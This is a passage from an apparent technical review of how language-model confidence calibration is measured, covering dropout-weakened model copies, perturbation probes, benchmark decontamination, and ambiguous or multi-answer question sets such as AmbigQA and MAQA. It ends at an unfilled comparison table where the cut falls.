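Artificial uncertainty seems mainly to reduce the mapping error. On GPQA, dropout lowered the ECE of Llama's before-answer probe from 0.728 to 0.275 and its Brier score from 0.719 to 0.267. Lowering a constant confidence from 0.975 to 0.522 would have had almost the same effect, reducing the Brier score from 0.716 to 0.262. The probe's AUROC did rise slightly, from 0.550 to 0.592. Hager and colleagues compare their method to recalibration, the standard way of adjusting confidence to match accuracy, which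 normally needs marked answers to suitable questions.

### Disturbing a model to read its confidence

Another method disturbs a model's activations to find out how firmly it holds an answer it has already given. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, call this method CCPS. For each token of the answer, it starts from the final activations, $H_0$, and moves them in the direction d that reduces the token's probability fastest:

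$$H_s = H_0 + \epsilon_s d$$

The method takes five steps of increasing size $\epsilon_s$. It measures, among other things, how the token probabilities change and how large a step is needed to change the most likely token. A small classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the original answer is right. If a small step changes the most likely token, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

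Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice MMLU-Pro, its ECE was between 0.042 and 0.046, and its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.78. Across all the tests, its ECE was about 55% lower than that of the strongest earlier method and its AUROC was 6 points higher, so it improved ranking as well as calibration.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. CCPS had a Brier score of 0.200, compared with 0.219 for the best probe with artificial uncertainty, but the studies used different prompts. CCPS also learned from the models' real mistakes on a large collection of question sets. It does not create new mistakes, so if the model answered all the training questions correctly, CCPS would have no mistakes to learn from, and neither would an ordinary probe.

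### What a weakened copy could add to a test

Testers could use weakened copies of a model to compare ways of measuring confidence. They would give the same easy questions to copies with increasing dropout and check whether confidence falls with accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, but stated confidence falls only from 95% to 93%. If a probe's confidence in the same answers falls to 62%, the probe is a better guide to this kind of error. Because the questions stay the same, differences in wording or subject cannot explain the result.

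However, such a test measures the copy's calibration, not the original model's. Dropout can make a model fail to retrieve a fact it has learned, whereas the original may never have learned the fact needed to answer a new question. Its confidence could behave differently in the two cases. Dropout may also disrupt facts that the model saw only a few times while leaving heavily memorised answers intact, in which case the copy's errors would still provide little information about the memorised questions.

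*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* shows how difficult it is to make a model unlearn memorised test items before measuring its calibration, though this might seem a more direct solution. Its method trains five contaminated copies of the model on the same data in different orders and calculates the standard deviation σ of the probabilities they give to the right answer. It then multiplies the contaminated model's probability for that answer by 1 − 2σ, so a probability of 0.9 with σ = 0.2 becomes 0.54.

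On leaked questions from MMLU-Pro, a contaminated Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 60.6%, and a clean version scored 43.4%. The correction brought the contaminated model's score down to 43.7%, but for a typical question, the probability it gave the right answer still differed from the clean model's by 0.148, compared with 0.231 before the correction. Accuracy on questions that had not leaked also fell, from 42.2% to 30.0%. Retraining the model to produce the corrected probabilities lowered its accuracy on the leaked questions only to 52.1%, and cut its accuracy on the others to 33.3%.

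The correction also uses the answer key, because it lowers the probability of the right option and raises the others. It can therefore make a model less confident in its right answers, or turn them into wrong ones. A calibration score taken afterwards would partly measure the correction's effects.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (*When Benchmarks Leak*, 2026) instead make small changes to the vectors that represent the question's tokens. They train a separate network to choose changes that make the contaminated model's output probabilities resemble those of a less contaminated reference model. On leaked MMLU questions, this reduced a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 92.1% to 74.1%, still well above the 57.6% of a clean version. Allowing changes ten times as large brought accuracy within 3.2 points of the clean model's, but accuracy on an unrelated benchmark fell by 10.2 points. Because the network learns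 to make the model's probabilities resemble the reference's, a calibration score computed from them would partly reflect the reference model's calibration.

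## What do naturally ambiguous questions measure?

Many of the questions people ask already have more than one reasonable answer, so a tester can create uncertainty without damaging a question or a model. Such questions could challenge even a model that makes almost no factual errors, but its calibration score then depends on which answers the tester accepts.

### Three reasons for more than one answer

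Some questions have several readings. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example "When did the series The Office end?", which could refer to the British or the American series. The second reading can be easy to miss. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" looks precise, but Robert Borden held the office until July of that year and Arthur Meighen held it afterwards. This example comes from Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*

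Other questions are clear but have several right answers. For example, "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" can be answered with heat, fuel or oxygen, the three things a fire needs. Asking for clarification would not help, because the asker would accept any of them.

Informed people disagree about the answers to a third kind of question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" from NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. The collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes", and the intellectual progress of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds supports "no".

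A confidence of 60% means something different in each case. For the question about The Office, it can mean a 60% chance that the asker meant the American series. For the fire triangle, a model with good knowledge of the subject should be 100% confident in "oxygen", even if another attempt would have produced "heat". For the Dark Ages, 60% could be the model's estimate of the share of historians who agree with the claim, or of the probability that the claim is true.

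### How researchers built AmbigQA and MAQA

The best-known collection of questions with several readings is AmbigQA, from 2020. It covers 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The task is to find every plausible answer to each question, then write an unambiguous version of the question for each answer. More than half of the questions were ambiguous, often because they did not identify an event, person or thing precisely enough.

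The labels list the plausible answers but not how many people asking the question want each one. Nan and colleagues also call the ambiguity labels subjective and note that a question people marked as ambiguous may not be ambiguous to a model.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, collected clear questions with several right answers instead:

| Part of MAQA | Questions | Average number of answers | Source |
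|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 592 | 4.5 | Natural Questions |
| Long lists | 50 | 32.7 | Newly written |
| Mathematics | 400 | 6.9 | 200 new, 150 from GSM8K, 50 from MMLU |
| Common sense | 1,000 | 4.0 | StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions |

GPT-4-turbo rewrote the world-knowledge questions to ask for all the answers, discarded those with only one answer, and removed ambiguous ones. Yang and colleagues then checked the remaining questions and answers by hand. Each common-sense item combines 5 to 15 true-or-false questions and asks which are true, so it has several answers because of its format, not because of how people naturally ask questions.

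### The score depends on the marking rule

Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, and 60% of askers mean the first. One model answers the first reading with 60% confidence, and another gives the same answer with 100% confidence. The table shows each model's confidence minus its accuracy under three marking rules:

| What counts as right | Accuracy | Gap at 60% confidence | Gap at 100% confidence |
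|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to the reading each asker intended | 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Any listed answer | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Only a request for clarification | 0 | +0.6 | +1 |

The first rule makes the cautious model look calibrated, and the second makes the certain model look calibrated, although neither model has changed.

Marking answers against what the asker meant suits a system that must answer at once, but AmbigQA does not record what each asker meant. Researchers therefore usually accept any listed answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, for example, compare each answer with every reference answer and keep the best match, which they describe as common practice. This rule penalises a model that lowers its confidence because a question is ambiguous.

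If only a request for clarification counts as right, the test mostly measures whether the model notices the ambiguity. Models have often been poor at this. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier prompting methods for detecting ambiguous questions mostly did no better than random guessing. A model's confidence in an answer is also hard to interpret when the tester will mark every answer wrong. It would be better to ask the model for the probability that the question needs clarification, and compare that probability with the labels.

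Even with a fixed rule, a single confidence figure can combine doubt about what the asker meant with doubt about the answer. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the first reading of a question and a 90% probability to its answer being correct under that reading. Its chance of giving the intended answer is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A model that assigns 90% to the reading and 60% to the answer has the same chance. The tester can distinguish the two models by asking the question with the first reading made explicit. The first model should then state 90% confidence and the second 60%.

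Nan and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using questions from AmbigQA and from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers disagreed most. Another model, o1-mini, then used the answers to classify the cause of the disagreement as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the questions greatly reduced disagreement that o1-mini had attributed to ambiguity, but hardly changed disagreement it had attributed to missing knowledge. A clarification can also hint at the answer, so some of the reduction may not be due to ambiguity.

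### Several answers lower discrimination more than several readings

Yang and colleagues tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on questions with one answer and with several. They state that they did not test calibration. These are the AUROC values for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Source of confidence | MAQA world knowledge: one answer | Several answers | AmbigQA: one answer | Several answers |
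|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Spread of token probabilities (entropy) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The one-answer questions in the first column come from Natural Questions, not MAQA. When questions had several answers, the AUROC of the highest token probability fell by 0.12 in the MAQA comparison but by only 0.02 on AmbigQA. Yang and colleagues explain that an ambiguous question usually still asks for one answer, so the model picks one reading and answers as if the question were clear. A MAQA question asks for a list, so the model has to consider more than one answer. The comparison covers only one model, and the questions with several answers may also differ in difficulty.

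Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence when a question has a list of right answers. The probability of a correct answer's first token fell as the number of right answers grew, while the combined probability of the five most likely tokens stayed about the same. If a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four right answers, any answer it produces will be correct, but the model will look underconfident by 0.75. A tester who accepts any listed answer should add up the probabilities of all the acceptable answers before calculating the ECE.

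On the mathematics and common-sense questions, the models tended to assign high probabilities to the tokens they chose, especially after the first answer in a list. Yang and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but written reasoning also raises these probabilities, as it does on multiple-choice questions.

Agreement among samples worked well because a model that knows the full list can repeat it each time. Agreement would probably work less well if the tester asked for only one item from the list, because the samples could then differ and all be correct.

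### Answer distributions from Wikipedia

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, did ask for one item. They wanted to measure a model's lack of knowledge separately from the ambiguity in the question, which requires a reference probability for each acceptable answer. They estimated these probabilities from English Wikipedia in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each AmbigQA or MAQA question to ask for exactly one answer, and picked out its main keyword.
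2. A search found every passage that contained both the keyword and one of the listed answers.
3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage really stated the fact.
4. The researchers divided the number of confirmed passages for each answer by the total for all answers.

For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They discarded questions where any answer had no passages, leaving 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

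With p* for the reference distribution and p for the model's, they split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$CE(p^*,p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The cross-entropy (CE) is the sum of the entropy H(p*), which is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the KL divergence, which is the epistemic uncertainty. If the target distribution p* is 67% "Elsa" and 33% "Anna", a model that outputs the two names in those proportions has a KL divergence of zero.

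They then checked how well several estimates of uncertainty ranked questions by this divergence. They used the concordance, which works like an AUROC. TriviaQA served as the comparison without ambiguity. These are averages of the published values for six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Estimate of uncertainty | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 30 sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
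| Small neural network reading the activations | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous data as close to random. That description fits MAQA better than AmbigQA, where the estimates were still somewhat informative. When the task was only to predict whether Gemma 3 12B's divergence was above or below ln 2, the spread of the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on MAQA. They attribute the difference largely to AmbigQA questions for which almost all the reference probability is on one answer.

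The problem was worse for larger models on MAQA. The concordance for the spread of answers rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The researchers suggest that small models give scattered answers when they don't know the facts, so the scatter is informative. As models learn more, a larger share of the remaining scatter reflects choice among right answers.

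The reference probabilities are the weakest part of the study. They measure how often Wikipedia states a fact, not how many people mean a given reading or would accept a given answer. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet its divergence is about 0.9. A model that gives a probability of only about 40% to the one right answer to another question has the same divergence. Some of what the study counts as missing knowledge is therefore a mismatch with Wikipedia's frequencies.

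Tomov and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. They also found similar distributions in two other large text collections, and found that models came closer to the reference on facts that Wikipedia mentions more often. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

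### What answer probabilities cannot reveal

Their theoretical argument does not depend on Wikipedia. If a question has only one right answer, y*, the divergence reduces to −ln p(y*). A model that spreads its probability evenly over two answers gives the right one at most 0.5, so its divergence is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, and low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely as long as the model is rarely confident and wrong.

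When a question is ambiguous, neither a model's probabilities nor disagreement among several models reliably measures divergence from the reference distribution. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Georgia gives Tbilisi and Atlanta 0.5 each. If half of the askers mean the country and half mean the US state, the model matches the reference distribution exactly and its divergence is zero. If everyone means the country, its divergence is 0.69. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can tell the cases apart. Disagreement among models has a similar weakness, because their average may match the reference distribution even when each model differs from it.

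The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that the estimates must fail on a typical set of questions. It also does not cover probes, which read activations instead of answer probabilities, so the evidence against probes comes only from experiments. A tester can also avoid the limit by asking clarified versions of the question, whose answers provide information missing from the original probabilities.

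The argument also doesn't count against calibration tests in general. If half of the people asking for the capital of Georgia mean the country and half mean the US state, a confidence of 0.5 in Tbilisi is calibrated, whether or not a formula can show why the model is uncertain. A test that uses ambiguous questions and marks answers by the intended reading measures the model's total uncertainty.

### How many human labels does a question need?

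When informed people disagree, the natural reference for a model's confidence is the share of them who give each answer. If 70% of historians would answer "no" to the question about the Dark Ages, a model that answers "no" with 70% confidence is calibrated, because its confidence matches the chance that a randomly chosen historian would agree. The same model is underconfident by 30 percentage points if the majority answer is treated as the correct one.

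Estimating such a share takes many labels. With 5 labels and a true share of 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so a three-to-two split is almost no evidence of the true share. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 points. NCQA does not solve this problem, because it has only 434 questions and marks the Dark Ages question only as having both answers.

FolkTexts, a set of questions based on survey responses, is closer to what a tester needs. Tomov and colleagues note that it has no reference distribution for each question, but that researchers mainly use it to test calibration. One response per question can be enough for that. If a model gives 70% confidence to 1,000 answers and 70% of them match the respondents' answers, the model is calibrated on that group. A tester needs many labels per question to find out whether the confidence was right for a particular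 question, or how much of the uncertainty the model could have removed.

### Ambiguity as a signal for predicting errors

Ambiguity weakens the link between uncertainty and error, so a system could interpret its uncertainty differently on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the link with six measures of uncertainty on AmbigQA, NCQA and TriviaQA. On clear questions, errors became much more common as uncertainty rose. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was low or high.

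They trained one small network, $E_u$, to predict errors on unambiguous questions and another, $E_a$, to predict them on ambiguous ones. A classifier estimates the probability $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous, and the system combines the two predictions, using x for the measures of uncertainty:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

Information about ambiguity improved the prediction rejection ratio by over 10 points for some measures. This ratio shows how much a system gains by rejecting its least certain answers first, so it measures how well the system ranks answers by certainty, not calibration. The same approach could improve calibration if a developer fitted separate corrections for clear and ambiguous questions, but the study did not test this.

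The spread of a model's answers is a poor way to find ambiguous questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, this spread separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, while activations in a middle layer reached 0.73. On TriviaQA, both scored 0.56.

The study also gives a reason to distrust errors on supposedly clear tests. A Qwen model labelled about 16% of TriviaQA questions as ambiguous. Suppose a model knows every fact but reads 40% of those questions differently from the answer key. The tester would mark 6.4% of its answers wrong, so if the model were 98% confident, it would look overconfident by 4.4 percentage points despite making no factual errors. On a test where models already score near the maximum, such cases could make up most of the remaining errors.

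### Measuring readings instead of answers

Nahum and colleagues propose detecting ambiguity without using the model's answers. Earlier methods generate several clarifications of a question, answer each one, and treat differences among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. This can miss ambiguity when a model lacks knowledge and gives the same guess for every reading, and it can find ambiguity where there is none when a model answers two equivalent clarifications differently.

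Their method prompts a language model for possible clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. It can also weight the readings by how likely they are. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money. If the three readings have equal weights, the entropy is 1.10. If the American reading has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy falls to 0.39. A model that reliably gives the correct answer for the American reading could then reasonably assign that answer 90% confidence.

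The best version detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers. The average covers a set of questions about images, a set of database queries and AmbigQA. The gain is small and detection is still weak, but the method used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as many output tokens as the methods that use answers. Its estimates were also less correlated with epistemic uncertainty.

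A calibration test also has to consider whether the different readings of a question lead to different answers. Nahum and colleagues note that "What is the tallest building in the world?" can refer to the height of the tip or of the highest occupied floor, and that both readings may lead to the same building. They count this as hidden ambiguity because it could matter later in the conversation. But when both readings do lead to the same building, a model that names it is correct under either one, so the ambiguity is no reason for lower confidence. The weights given to the readings are also a model's estimates of what people mean, so a tester would have to check them against what people asking the question actually meant before using them as true probabilities.

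### Does ambiguity survive memorisation?

Learning every fact about both versions of The Office would not help a model determine which one someone has in mind. In that sense, memorisation does less to remove ambiguity than to remove ordinary difficulty. But a model may have memorised one answer to the exact question and give it without accounting for the alternatives.

Models may have memorised answers to AmbigQA's questions, which come from Natural Questions, a public and widely used dataset that includes answers. None of these studies measured whether models had done so, so what follows is inference.

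Suppose 100 questions each have two readings, and 60% of askers mean one and 40% mean the other. A model has memorised the answer to the more common reading for 50 of the questions, and gives it with 100% confidence. On the other 50, it answers the more common reading with 60% confidence.

| Marking rule | Gap on memorised questions | Gap on the others | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | +0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
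| Any listed answer | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The two rules give the same ECE for opposite reasons. Marking by the intended reading counts the model's false certainty on memorised questions as an error. Accepting any listed answer, the usual rule, treats that certainty as correct and penalises the model's justified doubt on the other questions. If the model had memorised every question, its ECE under the usual rule would be zero, so the ambiguity would not have protected the test from memorisation.

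A model that repeatedly gives the same answer may not have memorised it. Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave the same answer in nearly every sample for most questions, even ambiguous ones, while the base models' answers varied more. As with the Llama models' sensitivity to wording, the training after pretraining is a likelier cause than memorisation during pretraining, although that later training could also have included some of the test questions.

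A model may also ask for clarification because it has memorised that a question is ambiguous. AmbigQA's labels have been public since 2020, so a model could have learned which of the dataset's questions are labelled ambiguous. New questions would avoid this, and lists of office-holders are an easy source of them. Canada changed prime minister during 1920 but not during 1925, so a model that recognises the ambiguity should ask for clarification when asked who was prime minister in 1920, but not when asked about 1925. A tester could write similar pairs for hundreds of offices, then ask people which answer they would expect to estimate how common each reading is.

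## Do induced uncertainty and natural ambiguity give the same verdict?

A tester can make a clear question ambiguous in seconds by removing a word, but collecting questions that people really asked ambiguously is slow. If a model's confidence responded to both kinds in the same way, the tester could use manufactured questions to predict how the model handles natural ones. The closest experiment so far, which compares several versions of the same question, suggests that results depend heavily on the source of the uncertainty.

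### One question in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues started with 592 questions from MAQA that have several right answers. They used GPT-5 to write three versions of each:

- Single answer: the researchers chose one of the right answers at random, and GPT-5 reworded the question so that only that answer fitted.
- Several answers: GPT-5 reworded the question to ask for any one item, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
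- Ambiguous: GPT-5 removed a necessary detail from the single-answer version. In one example, "the Jammu region" became "that region".

Graduate students checked every version and used web searches to confirm the single answers. If any version of a question could not be fixed, the researchers discarded all three, which left 539 triplets. The students edited 218 ambiguous versions, compared with 67 single-answer and 48 several-answer versions, because GPT-5 often removed too much or too little.

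The researchers tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 marked the answers, and in a sample from each version it agreed with a human marker at least 98% of the time. On ambiguous questions, an answer counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

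### The prediction-rejection ratio

The study's main score is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards its least certain answers. Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the answers at 0.9 and 0.7 are right. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of them:

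| Order of rejection | None rejected | 1 rejected | 2 rejected | 3 rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence first | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Wrong answers first (perfect) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The PRR is the improvement over random rejection, as a share of the best possible improvement. With A for the average accuracy, or the area under the corresponding curve:

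$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, the score is about 0.57. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. Goloburda and colleagues stop at 75% rejection, as in the example.

If the model in the example halved all its confidences, its PRR would still be 0.57. Like the AUROC, the PRR therefore measures discrimination, not calibration.

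### Results for the three versions

The table gives the average PRR over the five models for five of the 16 methods. The ambiguous questions appear only in mixtures, because the models got almost none of them right.

| Method | Single answer | Several answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
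| Spread of meanings among samples (semantic entropy) | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of samples close in meaning to the answer (semantic density) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated in a second step | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did best on single-answer questions. The performance of stated confidence fell furthest when questions had several answers, where it ranked last, but it ranked tenth when the test included ambiguous questions. Across all the methods, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.64, so a method that works well for one kind of uncertainty often, but not always, works well for the other.

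The averages hide large differences between models. These are the PRR scores for the probability of the whole answer:

| Model | Single answer | Several answers | Single answer and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 | 0.284 | 0.424 |

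Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 account for almost 90% of the average drop on questions with several answers. Larger models may have learned more of the valid answers and so spread their probability more widely. Gaps in MAQA's answer lists could also contribute, because a model is marked wrong when it confidently gives a correct answer that isn't listed. Chance matters too, since GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several answers.

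Adding ambiguous questions lowered every model's score but also changed what the score measured. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so on the mixed set it gave 539 wrong answers to ambiguous questions and only 28 to clear ones. Its score on that set mostly measures whether it was less confident on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. GPT-4.1's stated confidence ranked answers very well on the single-answer set, with a PRR of 0.855, but its PRR on the mixed set was only 0.305.

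### Too unsure and too sure

When a question has several right answers, a model can look less certain than it should be, because it divides its probability among them. Its samples agree less often for the same reason.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, 18 are correct, with 12 naming ibuprofen and 6 naming acetaminophen. If confidence is measured by agreement among the samples, acetaminophen gets only 0.3.

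Their test set, MACE, has 12,000 questions in six subject areas, with one, two, four or six right answers each. The questions in each area use the same templates and differ only in details such as the range of years. Wang and colleagues use the AUROC as their main score, but they also publish mean confidence and accuracy, which show the direction of the calibration error. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one right answer to 61.7% with six. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points:

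| Source of confidence | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | +3.3 | −25.8 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | +29.6 | +9.3 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | +31.2 | +13.7 |
| Stated confidence | +46.8 | +30.6 |

As questions gained more right answers, the agreement method went from slightly overconfident to severely underconfident. The other three methods were badly overconfident on questions with one right answer, so adding right answers made them look better calibrated. A tester who used only stated confidence would conclude that questions with several right answers improve calibration, while one who used only agreement would conclude the opposite.

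Ambiguity had a different effect in Goloburda and colleagues' study. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered it, asking for clarification in only 23 of 2,695 cases. Gemma's uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions it got wrong. A system that rejected uncertain answers would therefore have kept many answers to questions that nobody could answer without more information.

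The prompt may have contributed to this behaviour, because it told the models to give only a short answer, with no extra text. A model that followed this instruction closely might not ask for clarification even if it noticed the ambiguity. The marking rule also makes overconfidence almost inevitable, because it counts every direct answer as wrong.

### Manufactured ambiguity is not quite natural ambiguity

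The ambiguous questions in the triplets resemble corrupted questions. A reader can tell from a phrase such as "that region" that something is missing, whereas "When did the series The Office end?" looks complete. A model could learn to notice phrases that refer to nothing and still fail to notice that The Office has more than one version.

A model may also be able to infer the information missing from a question. In one example from GPT-5's instructions, the question is which club first won "all three of those tournaments" in European football. Someone who knows the sport could guess the tournaments and correctly answer Juventus, but that answer would be wrong under the marking rule.

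Semantic entropy also performs worse on naturally ambiguous questions, but the results are hard to compare. For Qwen 2.5 14B, adding manufactured ambiguity lowered the method's PRR from 0.533 to 0.392. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, using the newer Qwen3 14B, report a PRR of 0.641 on TriviaQA and 0.421 on AmbigQA. But AmbigQA was also harder for that model, and its marking accepted any listed answer, so the similar drops may have different causes.

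### Can a probe learn ignorance from ambiguity?

Hager and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 AmbigQA questions labelled for ambiguity, rather than on a weakened model's mistakes. They then used each probe's output as the original model's confidence on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. If the model represents uncertainty about a question's meaning similarly to missing knowledge, these probes should predict which hard questions it will get wrong.

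The results were mixed. The table shows how many scores improved for each model, out of four combinations of test and probe position:

| Model | Brier score improved | ECE improved | AUROC improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Brier score improved in 8 of the 12 settings, but the AUROC fell in 7. The paper's text reports that three AUROC values fell below chance, but its table shows only two below chance, 0.435 and 0.451. The setting with 0.451 was already below chance with the ordinary probe, at 0.467.

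On average the approach was not much worse than unlearning, although Hager and colleagues call it ineffective. Its mean Brier score was 0.37, compared with 0.46 for ordinary probes, 0.35 for unlearning and 0.32 for dropout. It did far better than unlearning or dropout in one case, Gemma on GPQA with the probe reading the activations before the answer, where its Brier score was 0.257, compared with 0.585 for dropout. The main problem is that the gains are unreliable and come mostly from a change in the general level of confidence.

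A probe can detect ambiguous questions and still be poor at predicting whether the model will answer correctly. On AmbigQA, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 63.1% of the clear questions and 60.2% of the ambiguous ones, when any listed answer counted. Even a perfect ambiguity detector would therefore separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.52.

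The mismatch is greater on GPQA because experts wrote its questions to have one answer. An ideal ambiguity detector would classify almost all of them as clear, including those the model cannot answer. If the tester takes "clear" to mean that the model is likely to be right, the model will look overconfident.

The probes may have improved the Brier score simply because more than half of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, which made their training labels much more balanced than those of an ordinary probe, trained on answers that were nearly all correct. More balanced labels would tend to lower the probes' confidence, which helps most when a model is often wrong. Phi-4 was the most accurate of the three models and had the least to gain, although the published scores do not show whether its probes were too confident or too cautious.

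### Ambiguity as extra information

Ambiguity may be more useful alongside other measures of uncertainty than as a substitute for them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", whose accepted answers include 256 and 21. A system that used only semantic entropy put the chance that the model's answer was wrong at 73.8%. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered that figure to almost zero.

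For Qwen3 14B, their system for combining the two signals raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. True ambiguity labels helped less than predicted ones, raising the PRR to only 0.471 and 0.673. The classifier that predicted ambiguity may have picked up other signs of error, such as difficulty. When the system already used all six measures of uncertainty, adding predicted ambiguity raised the PRR by only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA. The researchers also chose their settings on the questions they used for the final scores, which may have inflated the gains.

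*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) measures calibration itself. Nikas et al. subtracted the model's average activations on clear rewrites of ambiguous sentences from its average activations on the ambiguous versions. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that should represent ambiguity. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for changing its activations in other directions.

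On AmbigQA, they used a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Treatment | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.543 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning along random directions | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning along ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Fine-tuning along random directions produced about 90% of the improvement, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with ambiguity. The rest may reflect ambiguity or something related to it. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or other forms of uncertainty.

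### The sources of uncertainty compared

Two recent tests use questions that models are less likely to have memorised. *MSQA* (2026) has factual questions from many languages and cultures. When models reported over 90% confidence, most were right 20 to 50% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate of the 15 models tested was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random.

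The table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. An empty cell means none of the studies described so far measured the effect. The figures come from different models and methods, so they do not show which source of uncertainty is hardest.

| Source of uncertainty | Right confidence | ECE | AUROC | Can memorisation defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
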